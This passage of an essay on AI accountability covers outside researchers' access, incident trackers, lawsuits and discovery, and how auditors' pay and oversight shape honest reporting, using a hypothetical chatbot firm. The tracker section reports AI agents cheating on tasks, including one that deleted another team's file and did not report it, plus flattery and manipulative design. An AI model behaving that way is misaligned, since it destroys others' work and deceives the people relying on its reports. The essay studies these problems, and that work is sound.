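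Article 40 wouldn't help anyone study Tarn. The company has several million users, far below the threshold, and a chatbot may not count as a platform or search engine. A law for AI companies could copy the four steps with a lower threshold. But chatbot conversations are more intimate than most social media posts, so the researcher might have to send an analysis to run on the company's computers and receive only totals.

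### Incident databases, scorecards and trackers

Some organisations inform the public directly instead of going through the company. The AI Incident Database collects reports and groups those about the same event, and the OECD runs a similar monitor that scans news articles automatically. Both can reveal that different products have failed in the same way.

Incident databases can't be used to estimate how common a harm is. A popular chatbot will attract more reports than an obscure one even if it is safer, and a death that no journalist connects with a chatbot won't appear in a database compiled from news reports. Complaints are still useful evidence. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. They also cite a study which found that people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods used a city complaint line less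 readily. An incident database that waits for complaints will probably have the same bias, which its operators could reduce by seeking reports from groups they rarely hear from.

Scorecards grade whole companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and in five of its six areas, while OpenAI led on risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral received failing grades. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in a single edition, so companies can compete for a better rank. Anthropic earned its lead through relatively strong transparency, an established safety framework, research and governance. These are mostly things a company does or publishes, and a well-documented company could still sell a product that harms people.

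Trackers test the models themselves. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks. Each model faces 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and didn't report it.

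OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference that a single grade for Google would hide. The tracker also covers everyday problems such as flattery and manipulative design. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on flattery and 30.7% on manipulative design (lower is better).

Even low percentages need careful reading. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra will succeed at 1.4%. If each attempt were independent, 50 attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success. The figure also doesn't show the public whether the answer would help anyone build a weapon.

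Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the questions. It also has commercial interests in the field. On 2 December its changelog listed new results for a model that shares the name of its own product, Cygnet, and a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, but a second tracker with different questions would be a useful check on Gray Swan's.

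### Misuse, weak methods and selective attention

Companies can reasonably fear that attackers will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbor protects people based on what they do, whoever they are. Someone who uses a model to hack a hospital breaks the rules and loses the protection. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the conduct, but less well for account suspensions, because leaving a suspicious account open during an investigation could allow real damage. For risky work, advance approval from a university that takes responsibility for any misuse seems better, with a quick appeal for everyone else.

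Giving outsiders access to users' data also creates a risk of misuse. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to a political consultancy. Nobody had independently vetted the project, and the data left Facebook's control. The EU's vetting and secure environments address both failures, but they also slow down honest researchers.

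The second objection is that outsiders' methods are weak. They usually have only black-box access, so when a chatbot refuses a request they may not know whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked it. The company may also change the model halfway through a study. Some outsiders are careless. But official inspectors are inconsistent too. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review improved their consistency in a randomised trial. The same remedies could help outside AI testers, and those who publish their methods let others find their mistakes.

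Critics also accuse outsiders of choosing targets to suit their politics or their funders. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls them a partisan class posing as neutral experts, citing researchers who used to work on disinformation and the political views of METR's chief executive. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that many evaluation groups share staff and donors with the AI industry. The follow-up post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), adds that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

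These criticisms are about who the evaluators are and don't show that any particular finding is wrong. Readers should still know about an evaluator's ties, because the choice of tests can mislead even when every test is accurate. The worry about invitations applies much less to someone testing a public product through an ordinary account, which is a good reason to protect such testing.

Many outsiders with different interests are less likely to all overlook the same problem, but some systems may not be tested at all. Researchers tend to choose famous chatbots because more people will be interested in the results, while a smaller company such as Tarn could go years without a serious outside test. No outsider is required to test Tarn's systems, and the company doesn't have to respond if someone does.

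## The case for binding rules and lawsuits ahead of audits

Some critics of AI auditing want lawmakers to focus less on audits and more on prohibitions, because a company can ignore a researcher's findings but not a ban. Others prefer lawsuits, because a court can force a company to hand over documents it would never show an auditor it had invited.

### How audits can displace rules

*Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues for prohibitions. It contrasts these bright-line rules with procedural duties, such as testing and documenting a system, which a company can fulfill completely while still selling the same product.

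Some software claims to read job applicants' emotions from their faces. An auditor could measure whether it misreads women more often than men, and the vendor could adjust it until the error rates matched. That would not settle whether employers should judge people by their expressions at all. The institute cites the critics Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who fear that work on algorithmic fairness crowds out such questions and draws energy away from deeper reforms. The EU answered the question about emotion recognition in its AI Act, which has banned the practice in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical and safety reasons.

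The institute argues that companies prefer procedures because they can treat them as a cost of doing business. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and that business supported voluntary frameworks. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others were then promoting their own auditing tools. But companies can close what they set up voluntarily. Twitter lost its ethics team after Elon Musk bought the company, and Microsoft laid off its entire AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

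Auditors also need a definition of harm, and where the law is vague, the industry can supply its own. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of how large platforms handle "systemic risks". The AI Now Institute warns that such a broad phrase lets a company or its auditor focus on the least threatening problems. The accounting firm Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods in the absence of official ones. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, go further and argue that current approaches can do harm, because industry-led standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts. They still want external audits, but with separate boards setting the standards.

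It is still undecided who writes the test. Rubio-Licht reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. Bak-Coleman finds that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, does not cover recent employment at an AI company, past consulting or pending job offers.

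The institute also objects to who does the work. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said in 2023 that audits leave "under-resourced third parties to police the technologies of multibillion-dollar tech giants". Asking affected communities to take part may make this worse, because people harmed by a product then have to spend time helping its maker find the fault. Under a ban, the company has to comply, though someone still has to catch it if it doesn't.

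The best-known name for the resulting danger, audit-washing, comes from *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a paper by Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu for the German Marshall Fund. A company audit-washes when it uses a weak or narrow audit to appear accountable, much as a polluter might advertise its recycling. Goodman and Tréhu don't reject audits, but they want anyone who requires one to specify who conducts it, what it covers, and why and how it is done. An audit of Tarn that covered only short conversations would be accurate, and Tarn could still use it to reassure parents whose children talk to the chatbot all night.

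The AI Now Institute prefers inspections that regulators carry out when they suspect a company of breaking a specific law. One of its examples is Trivago, a hotel-comparison website that advertised itself as a way to find the cheapest room. Australia's competition regulator sued, and experts examined the ranking algorithm for the court. In about two-thirds of listings, the most prominent offer was not the cheapest one available. The algorithm favoured booking sites that paid Trivago more per click. Because the question was whether Trivago had misled consumers, nobody had to agree on a general theory of algorithmic harm. The court fined the company A$44.7 million in 2022, about four years after the regulator sued.

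This argument is persuasive for products whose harm a legislature can define. It is weaker for general-purpose models, because even with a rule against helping to build biological weapons, someone must still test whether a model helps. The claim that audits displace stronger rules is also hard to prove. California's legislators dropped mandatory audits from their chatbot and frontier AI bills and passed the remaining rules, so audits were evidently not the easiest part to accept. Europe has adopted both bans and audits.

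The institute objects mainly to audits that companies commission or shape. It credits outside audits such as *Gender Shades* with building public pressure, and it supports legal protection for researchers.

### Whether assessment can be repaired

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) shares many of these worries but thinks better rules could make outside assessment useful. In its September 2026 work, CDT warns that companies could capture the process and use it to build "regulatory moats", requirements that established firms can afford and new rivals can't, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). CDT also notes that the industry's own proposals mostly target catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights. It cites New York City's law on hiring software as an audit requirement that appears too narrow to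 change what employers do.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the center's AI Governance Lab, has described what assessment needs in several places. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, argued that each method of assessment trades access for credibility. Tarn's own staff can see everything but few people will trust them, while a hostile outsider is more believable and sees much less. The requirements, applied to Tarn, look like this:

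- **A clear goal and a method that fits it.** If the aim is to discover unknown harms, a fixed test is the wrong method.
- **Agreed measures.** Two assessors should be able to test the same chatbot and compare their results.
- **Freedom to look further.** Bogen wants some assessors to work without limits on what they examine or how they describe their findings, since this creates outside pressure to act on them.
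- **Open methods.** Readers need to know what the assessor tested before they can judge a good result.
- **A way to report failure.** People outside Tarn who need to know about a failed check must hear of it.
- **A duty to repair.** Tarn has to fix the deficiencies that the assessor finds.
- **Clear responsibilities.** Everyone knows who conducts the test, who decides what follows and who makes sure that it happens.

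Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The White House accord includes few of these tools. A compulsory duty to repair would itself be a binding rule, so the center and the AI Now Institute are closer on this point than they seem. They disagree about whether legislators who have passed an audit law will go on to enact the other tools.

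### How discovery works

Lawsuits are a different way to get information, because the person asking for it is the company's opponent and has a judge's help. Suppose a man dies by suicide after talking with Tarn's chatbot for months, and his parents sue in a US federal court.

1. **Complaint.** The parents describe what happened and why they think Tarn is legally responsible. They might rely on conversations saved on their son's phone and on Tarn's advertisements. The complaint is normally public. Once Tarn expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant logs and messages.
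2. **Motion to dismiss.** Tarn asks the judge to end the case. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they plausibly support a legal claim. This can trap the parents, who may need Tarn's files to explain what Tarn did wrong but can't demand most of them until the case survives.
3. **Document demands.** The parents' lawyers ask for test results, complaints, staff messages and the weekend rota. Tarn normally has 30 days to answer and may object that a request is irrelevant or too expensive, in which case the judge decides. It can withhold confidential legal advice but must identify what it is withholding.
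4. **Depositions.** Lawyers question Tarn's employees under oath, usually for up to seven hours each. They can show an engineer a message about unreviewed flags and ask who else read it.
5. **Protective order.** Tarn asks the judge to restrict who may see sensitive documents. The two sides often agree on an order that lets each mark its own papers confidential, so the judge may never read most of them.
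6. **Trial or settlement.** Evidence that the parents present at a trial usually becomes public. If Tarn settles, most of what its opponents learned stays in their lawyers' files, and they may have to return or destroy it.
7. **Unsealing.** A newspaper can ask the court to open sealed records. American law presumes that the public may see documents that judges relied on, but this generally doesn't cover papers that the two sides exchanged and never filed.

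If Tarn refuses an auditor's request, the auditor can record the refusal in the report and infer that the withheld material is unfavorable to Tarn. A judge can fine Tarn for refusing. If Tarn deliberately destroyed messages to keep them from the parents, the judge can also tell the jury to presume that the messages were damaging. The parents' lawyers can follow leads from one document to the next, but an auditor may be unable to do so because its contract excluded the subject from the start.

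Courts outside the United States usually give claimants much less access to evidence. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, but later withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the European Parliament member Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when one company trains a model and others build products on it. A revised product liability directive fills part of the gap. It covers software sold from 9 December 2026 and lets a court order disclosure once an injured person has made a plausible case.

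### Wagner's argument and the tobacco documents

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, explained in *When All Else Fails* (2007) why lawsuits can uncover what regulators miss. Regulators have specialised staff and can act before anyone is hurt, so they ought to know more than a jury. Wagner argues that this advantage shrinks when the important facts are in a manufacturer's files, because the manufacturer has little reason to look for evidence of harm or disclose it. An agency often depends on what companies submit, has limited money and legal authority, and hears far more from industry than from the public. A lawyer who works for a share of the damages profits from finding the strongest evidence against the company. Wagner treats such lawsuits as a supplement to regulation, since officials can use the information that lawsuits uncover.

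The tobacco industry is the best-documented example. American smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, and for about four decades the companies paid no damages. They contested every step and argued that smokers had chosen the risk. In a case filed in 1983, a New Jersey jury awarded a smoker's husband $400,000, but an appeals court overturned the award and the family eventually dropped the suit.

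In 1994 the state of Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers. The plaintiffs hadn't chosen to smoke, and they could afford a long lawsuit. They obtained about 35 million pages of documents, and the judge ordered the companies to hand over internal indexes that helped the plaintiffs' lawyers search them. The companies tried to withhold many documents as legal advice. The judge released about 39,000 of these after finding evidence that the companies had used their lawyers to further a fraud.

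The companies settled in May 1998, just before the jury was due to decide. They agreed to pay the state about $6 billion and to open the documents to the public at depositories in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. The University of California, San Francisco now runs an online archive of more than 14 million tobacco documents from this and other cases.

Researchers could then compare the companies' public statements with their private communications. In a 1974 presentation, made public through a separate California lawsuit, a marketing executive at R.J. Reynolds called people aged 14 to 24 "tomorrow's cigarette business". In 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on internal documents in ruling that the companies had deceived the public for decades. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco in 2009.

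The documents also help explain why people distrust industry-funded bodies. In 1954 the cigarette companies set up a committee that promised independent research into smoking and health. Company lawyers later steered some projects at the committee's successor, and the industry used the research to suggest that the science was unsettled. The committee funded research and did not audit companies, but a company could use a friendly auditor in much the same way.

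Lawsuits weren't the only source of tobacco documents, however. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that represented the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages, and the copies reached a professor in San Francisco months before Minnesota sued. Tobacco is also an unusually favourable case for Wagner. The product killed people on an enormous scale, the companies could pay billions, and a state government was willing to pursue its lawsuit for almost four years. Tarn's victims might have none of these advantages.

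### What lawsuits miss

A lawsuit for damages normally begins after someone has been hurt, so it is a poor defence against an AI catastrophe, which could cost more than the developer could pay. The threat of a lawsuit may make a company more careful beforehand, but only if it expects to lose.

For a long time technology companies had little reason to expect this. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, observed that plaintiffs had had little success suing them, and proposed licensing AI engineers instead. Two months later a federal judge allowed a case against Character.AI over a teenager's death to proceed, so the earlier cases may be a poor guide to later ones. Audits could also strengthen such cases. *Liability rules and standards*, part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, finds that information produced for AI accountability can make lawsuits easier to bring and also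 help companies show that they acted responsibly. A published audit of Tarn might give the parents the facts they need to survive a motion to dismiss.

The parents would still generally have to show that the chatbot more likely than not contributed to their son's death. Suppose 1,000 of Tarn's users would have died by suicide without the chatbot, and 1,100 died with it. The chatbot caused only 100 of the 1,100 deaths, so these statistics alone would give the parents about a 9% chance of being right. They would need evidence about their own son, such as a conversation in which the chatbot discouraged him from calling a friend. A regulator or auditor with data on all the users could detect the 100 extra deaths without knowing which ones they were.

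Some injured people never learn that they have a claim. An applicant whom hiring software unfairly rejects may assume that someone else was better. A lawyer would also have little reason to take a case that was worth a few thousand dollars and needed an expert to examine the software, unless many applicants could sue together.

Discovery can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Tarn's lawyers may advise against studying long conversations because plaintiffs could use the study in court a few years later. This gives careless companies an advantage over those that investigate. A binding duty to test would reduce that advantage, since Tarn could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant.

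The most serious objection to lawsuits as a source of public information is secrecy. In 2019 Reuters examined 115 of the largest product-defect cases that federal judges had handled over two decades, each combining many individual lawsuits. It found that in about half of them, judges had let the companies keep information about public health and safety secret. In 85% of those cases, the judges had given no explanation. Both sides often want secrecy because the company avoids publicity and the injured person gets the money sooner, and no one in court represents future customers.

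The opioid cases show the harm that sealing court evidence can do. West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma in 2001 over its marketing of the painkiller OxyContin and settled for $10 million in 2004, while much of the evidence was still sealed. Kentucky settled its own case in 2015. The medical news site STAT asked a Kentucky court to release the records the following year, but Purdue's appeals delayed their release until 2019. Doctors kept prescribing the drug for years while evidence about how Purdue sold it remained sealed.

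Lawmakers can limit this secrecy. Since 1990, Florida law has forbidden courts to conceal information about public hazards. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a weaker federal version, but it has not passed. Plaintiffs can also make publication a condition of settlement, as Minnesota did, but a state can refuse a confidential settlement much more easily than a grieving family that needs the money.

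## Who pays, chooses and checks the auditor

An auditor hired by an AI company may lose money by finding evidence against it, because the company can hire another firm next year if it dislikes the report. Defenders of this arrangement reply that auditors depend on their reputations, and that a company gains little from the approval of a firm nobody believes. Both pressures exist, so the dispute is about which is stronger and whether better rules could change the balance.

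### When a false report pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that Tarn's chatbot fails in long conversations. The figures here are invented. The auditor expects $10 million in future fees from Tarn, and reporting the failure would raise the chance of losing them by 50 percentage points, an expected loss of $5 million. If the auditor leaves the failure out, there is a 5% chance that someone exposes the omission, which would cost the auditor $40 million in lost clients, fines and lawsuits. That is an expected loss of $2 million, so the auditor can expect to be $3 million better off by hiding the failure.

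Now suppose a public body assigns auditors at random and pays them a fixed fee, so Tarn can't dismiss an auditor for reporting bad news. The same body sends a second team to re-check some of their work, which raises the chance of exposure to 20%.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of a false report | Which pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn chooses, 5% exposure | $5 million | $2 million | False report, by $3 million |
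| Tarn chooses, 20% exposure | $5 million | $8 million | Honesty, by $3 million |
| Random assignment, 5% exposure | $0 | $2 million | Honesty, by $2 million |
| Random assignment, 20% exposure | $0 | $8 million | Honesty, by $8 million |

Either reform alone is enough on these figures, but each has a weakness. With assignment but no re-checks, Tarn could still bribe the auditor with a little over $2 million. With re-checks but no assignment, an auditor could still do better by filing a false report for a bigger client. If $20 million in fees were at stake, an honest report would cost the auditor $10 million and a false one only $8 million.

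The calculation also assumes that a false report can be proved false. An auditor who calls a serious weakness "an area for improvement" has almost no risk of being caught, and may not even notice the fee's influence.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested these reforms on real auditors in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions.

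The system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and reviewed their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

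The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly moved 233 to a new one for 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
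3. **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within about ten days. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did.

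| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although the cluster of readings just under the limit shows that some auditors were still making numbers up. Better audit firms can't explain the improvement, because the 15 firms that worked under both systems at once in the second year reported more pollution at plants that hadn't chosen them than at plants that had.

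Pollution also fell at plants in the new system. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* translates into a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

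Honest audits probably changed behaviour mainly where the plant had reason to fear the regulator's response. When the regulator found a plant exceeding a limit more than tenfold, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each achieved. But reported pollution in the new system jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Under both systems, about three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year. The researchers warn that the benefits might shrink after two years if re-checkers began to collude with auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

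Gujarat extended random assignment of environmental auditors to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. The plant still pays, but it can't choose a lenient auditor or negotiate the fee. India's national rules on environmental audits also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

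The most important result for AI may be how badly the old system worked. Auditors were certified, faced a limit on repeat engagements and could lose their licence, yet nearly three in ten readings were falsely reported as clean. A licence for independent verification organizations would need stronger safeguards than these.

### What the payer changes

Gujarat's auditors falsified measurements. AI auditors will also have to make judgements, and bond ratings show how payment can influence judgements. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its rival S&P kept charging investors until July 1974.

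*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers. Because the bonds were the same, changes in the economy or in the borrower would have affected both agencies' ratings. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

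Jiang and colleagues put the average increase in S&P's ratings at a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. A change of that size could have happened without anyone at S&P making up a number. The study can't show whether the earlier or later ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh before. But if S&P was only correcting harsh ratings, it is hard to see why ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest.

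Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the model in which the issuer pays, arguing that it produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets behind the 2008 financial crisis. This is evidence that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but they could still have rated all of them too generously.

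A different payer may also want a generous rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so these investors profit when a high-yielding bond gets a good rating.

Separating the people who bring in business from those who make the judgements may help. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. An AI audit firm could likewise bar the partner who sells the contract from signing the report.

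### Five ways to pay for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Brundage's co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, and some of these organizations could gain work if audits became common.

| Source of money | Who can cut it off | Example | Main weakness |
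|---|---|---|---|
| Client fees | The audited company | Auditors under the White House accord | A lenient auditor is more likely to keep the client |
| Levy with assigned auditors | The body that assigns them | Gujarat's fixed fees | The industry may lobby that body |
| Public budget | Legislators and ministers | CAISSI, UK AI Security Institute | Political pressure and low budgets |
| Donations | Donors | METR, Epoch AI | Nobody has to pay for the next audit |
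| Insurers | The insurer | AI Underwriting Company | Insurers care mainly about losses they cover |

**Client fees** are the easiest to arrange and put the cost on the company that creates the risk. Even in Gujarat, there was some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but that didn't stop the false reports. Brundage and colleagues want a fee that stays the same whatever the auditor finds. This protects only the current contract, so the auditor may still worry about getting the next one.

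A levy would make the industry pay for audits without letting a company choose its own auditor. With eight very large developers, the FRONTIER Act would require at least 24 reviews a year. At that minimum, if each review cost $5 million (an illustrative figure), the levy would have to raise $120 million a year, or $15 million per company. The $15 million is less than half a percent of the average annual AI spending needed to reach the Act's threshold.

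Assigning auditors would take away developers' right to refuse an auditor whose security they doubt, which they value. They could keep a limited form of that right. Tarn, for example, could object in writing to an assigned auditor on security grounds, and the assigning body would rule on the objection. If Tarn made that decision itself, it could use security as a pretext for rejecting strict auditors.

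**Public budgets** make an auditor depend on politicians for money instead of on the companies it audits. Governments can reduce the expense to taxpayers by charging companies fees. The US Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its budget from industry fees, and a drug company can't take its application to a more lenient American agency. But the agency negotiates its review deadlines with the industry whenever Congress renews the fees, which gives companies some influence over it.

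Donations pay for much of the independent testing of frontier models. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier companies. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million, seven times the yearly budget of the US government's testing centre. Its expenses in 2025 were $8.2 million, according to Impala's charity profile, *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. METR can therefore expand a great deal before money limits what it does.

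METR's rules on gifts were once looser. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, by METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, describes an earlier policy of accepting donations from lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. AVERI, which campaigns for frontier AI auditing, has been more relaxed about gifts. When it launched in January 2026, its donors included current and former frontier-company employees below executive rank, and it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for its first two years.

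An evaluator that takes no fees from a company may still need its goodwill. AI companies give METR access to models and a large amount of free use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise, including the offer of a "silent exit option". Companies had less to lose by joining if they could leave quietly, but the public might never learn which ones had backed out. METR kept control of publication. It sent participants the draft a week in advance to notify them, without asking for their approval, though it made minor edits in response to their comments.

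Donors may have interests of their own. The research group Epoch AI received $22.7 million from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. One of Coefficient Giving's main backers, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Readers should know about this connection if Epoch AI ever judges Anthropic, though it doesn't make Epoch AI's work unreliable.

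A charity can also decline work that the public needs. METR explained in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. A law that requires yearly audits needs auditors who are obliged to do them.

**Insurers** have the most obvious reason to want honest audits, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. American insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical equipment that might start fires. Even so, its commercial successor, UL Solutions, now charges the manufacturers whose products it tests.

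An AI insurer would care mainly about harms that led to claims. If Tarn's policy paid out at most $50 million, the insurer would lose no more from a $5 billion disaster than from a $50 million one. It would lose nothing from suicides that nobody connected to the chatbot. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide those requests quickly and require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

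Of the five, a levy with assigned auditors has the best evidence behind it for routine required audits. Donations are better suited to work that existing rules don't cover, such as investigating a new kind of failure.

### The money rules in the FRONTIER Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the developer still pays the auditor. For the yearly compliance audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the results. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest and how it manages them, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

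These rules would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but not from replacing a strict auditor the following year, which is what made false reports profitable in the invented example. The bill also doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would presumably count, but a lucrative consulting contract might not.

The rules are less complete for the licensed organizations that perform adequacy assessments than for compliance auditors. The bill requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set conflict-of-interest rules for these organizations and to make them disclose their funding sources. It bans payments that depend on the result of a compliance audit, but doesn't itself ban them for adequacy assessments. That omission seems odd, because an adequacy assessment involves more judgement and so gives the assessor more room to be generous.

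The bill contains the beginnings of a better system. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, which is effectively a re-check. But the bill doesn't require these re-checks to happen at any set rate or to be done by a different organization. The Under Secretary would also collect fees from large developers to fund a register of those developers, and Congress could collect an audit levy the same way.

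The bill would weaken licensed organizations' incentive to report honestly by giving them immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If lawsuits account for $15 million of the $40 million that the invented auditor would lose if exposed, immunity would cut that loss to $25 million. A false report with a 20% chance of exposure would then cost an expected $5 million, the same as an honest one. The re-checks would no longer be enough unless the government also took over the choice of auditor.

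### Who checks the auditors

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, shows how an auditor can fail without being corrupt. PIP made breast implants and filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, a notified body that PIP had hired, certified the company's quality system for more than a decade. It announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010 after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

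PIP's founder went to prison. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too, but a Paris appeals court found in 2021 that it had been negligent. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the company's purchase records, but had to act on signs that a device might be unsafe. The EU's newer medical-device rules require surprise audits at least once every five years.

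The fee may have made TÜV Rheinland less curious, but nobody has shown that it did. An assigned auditor who announced every visit could have missed the silicone too. An AI company could similarly prepare a model specially for the auditor, and changing who pays for the audit wouldn't reveal it.

Accounting has the longest experience of checking auditors. Before 2002, American audit firms reviewed one another. Within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001, Deloitte completed a review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and gave it a clean opinion. Congress then passed a law that replaced these peer reviews with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for most of the board's work. The law also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to audit clients and made a committee of independent directors responsible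 for choosing the auditor.

There is some evidence that inspection works. Some countries refused to let the American board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared those firms with foreign auditors that the board could inspect. The inspectable auditors more often warned that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

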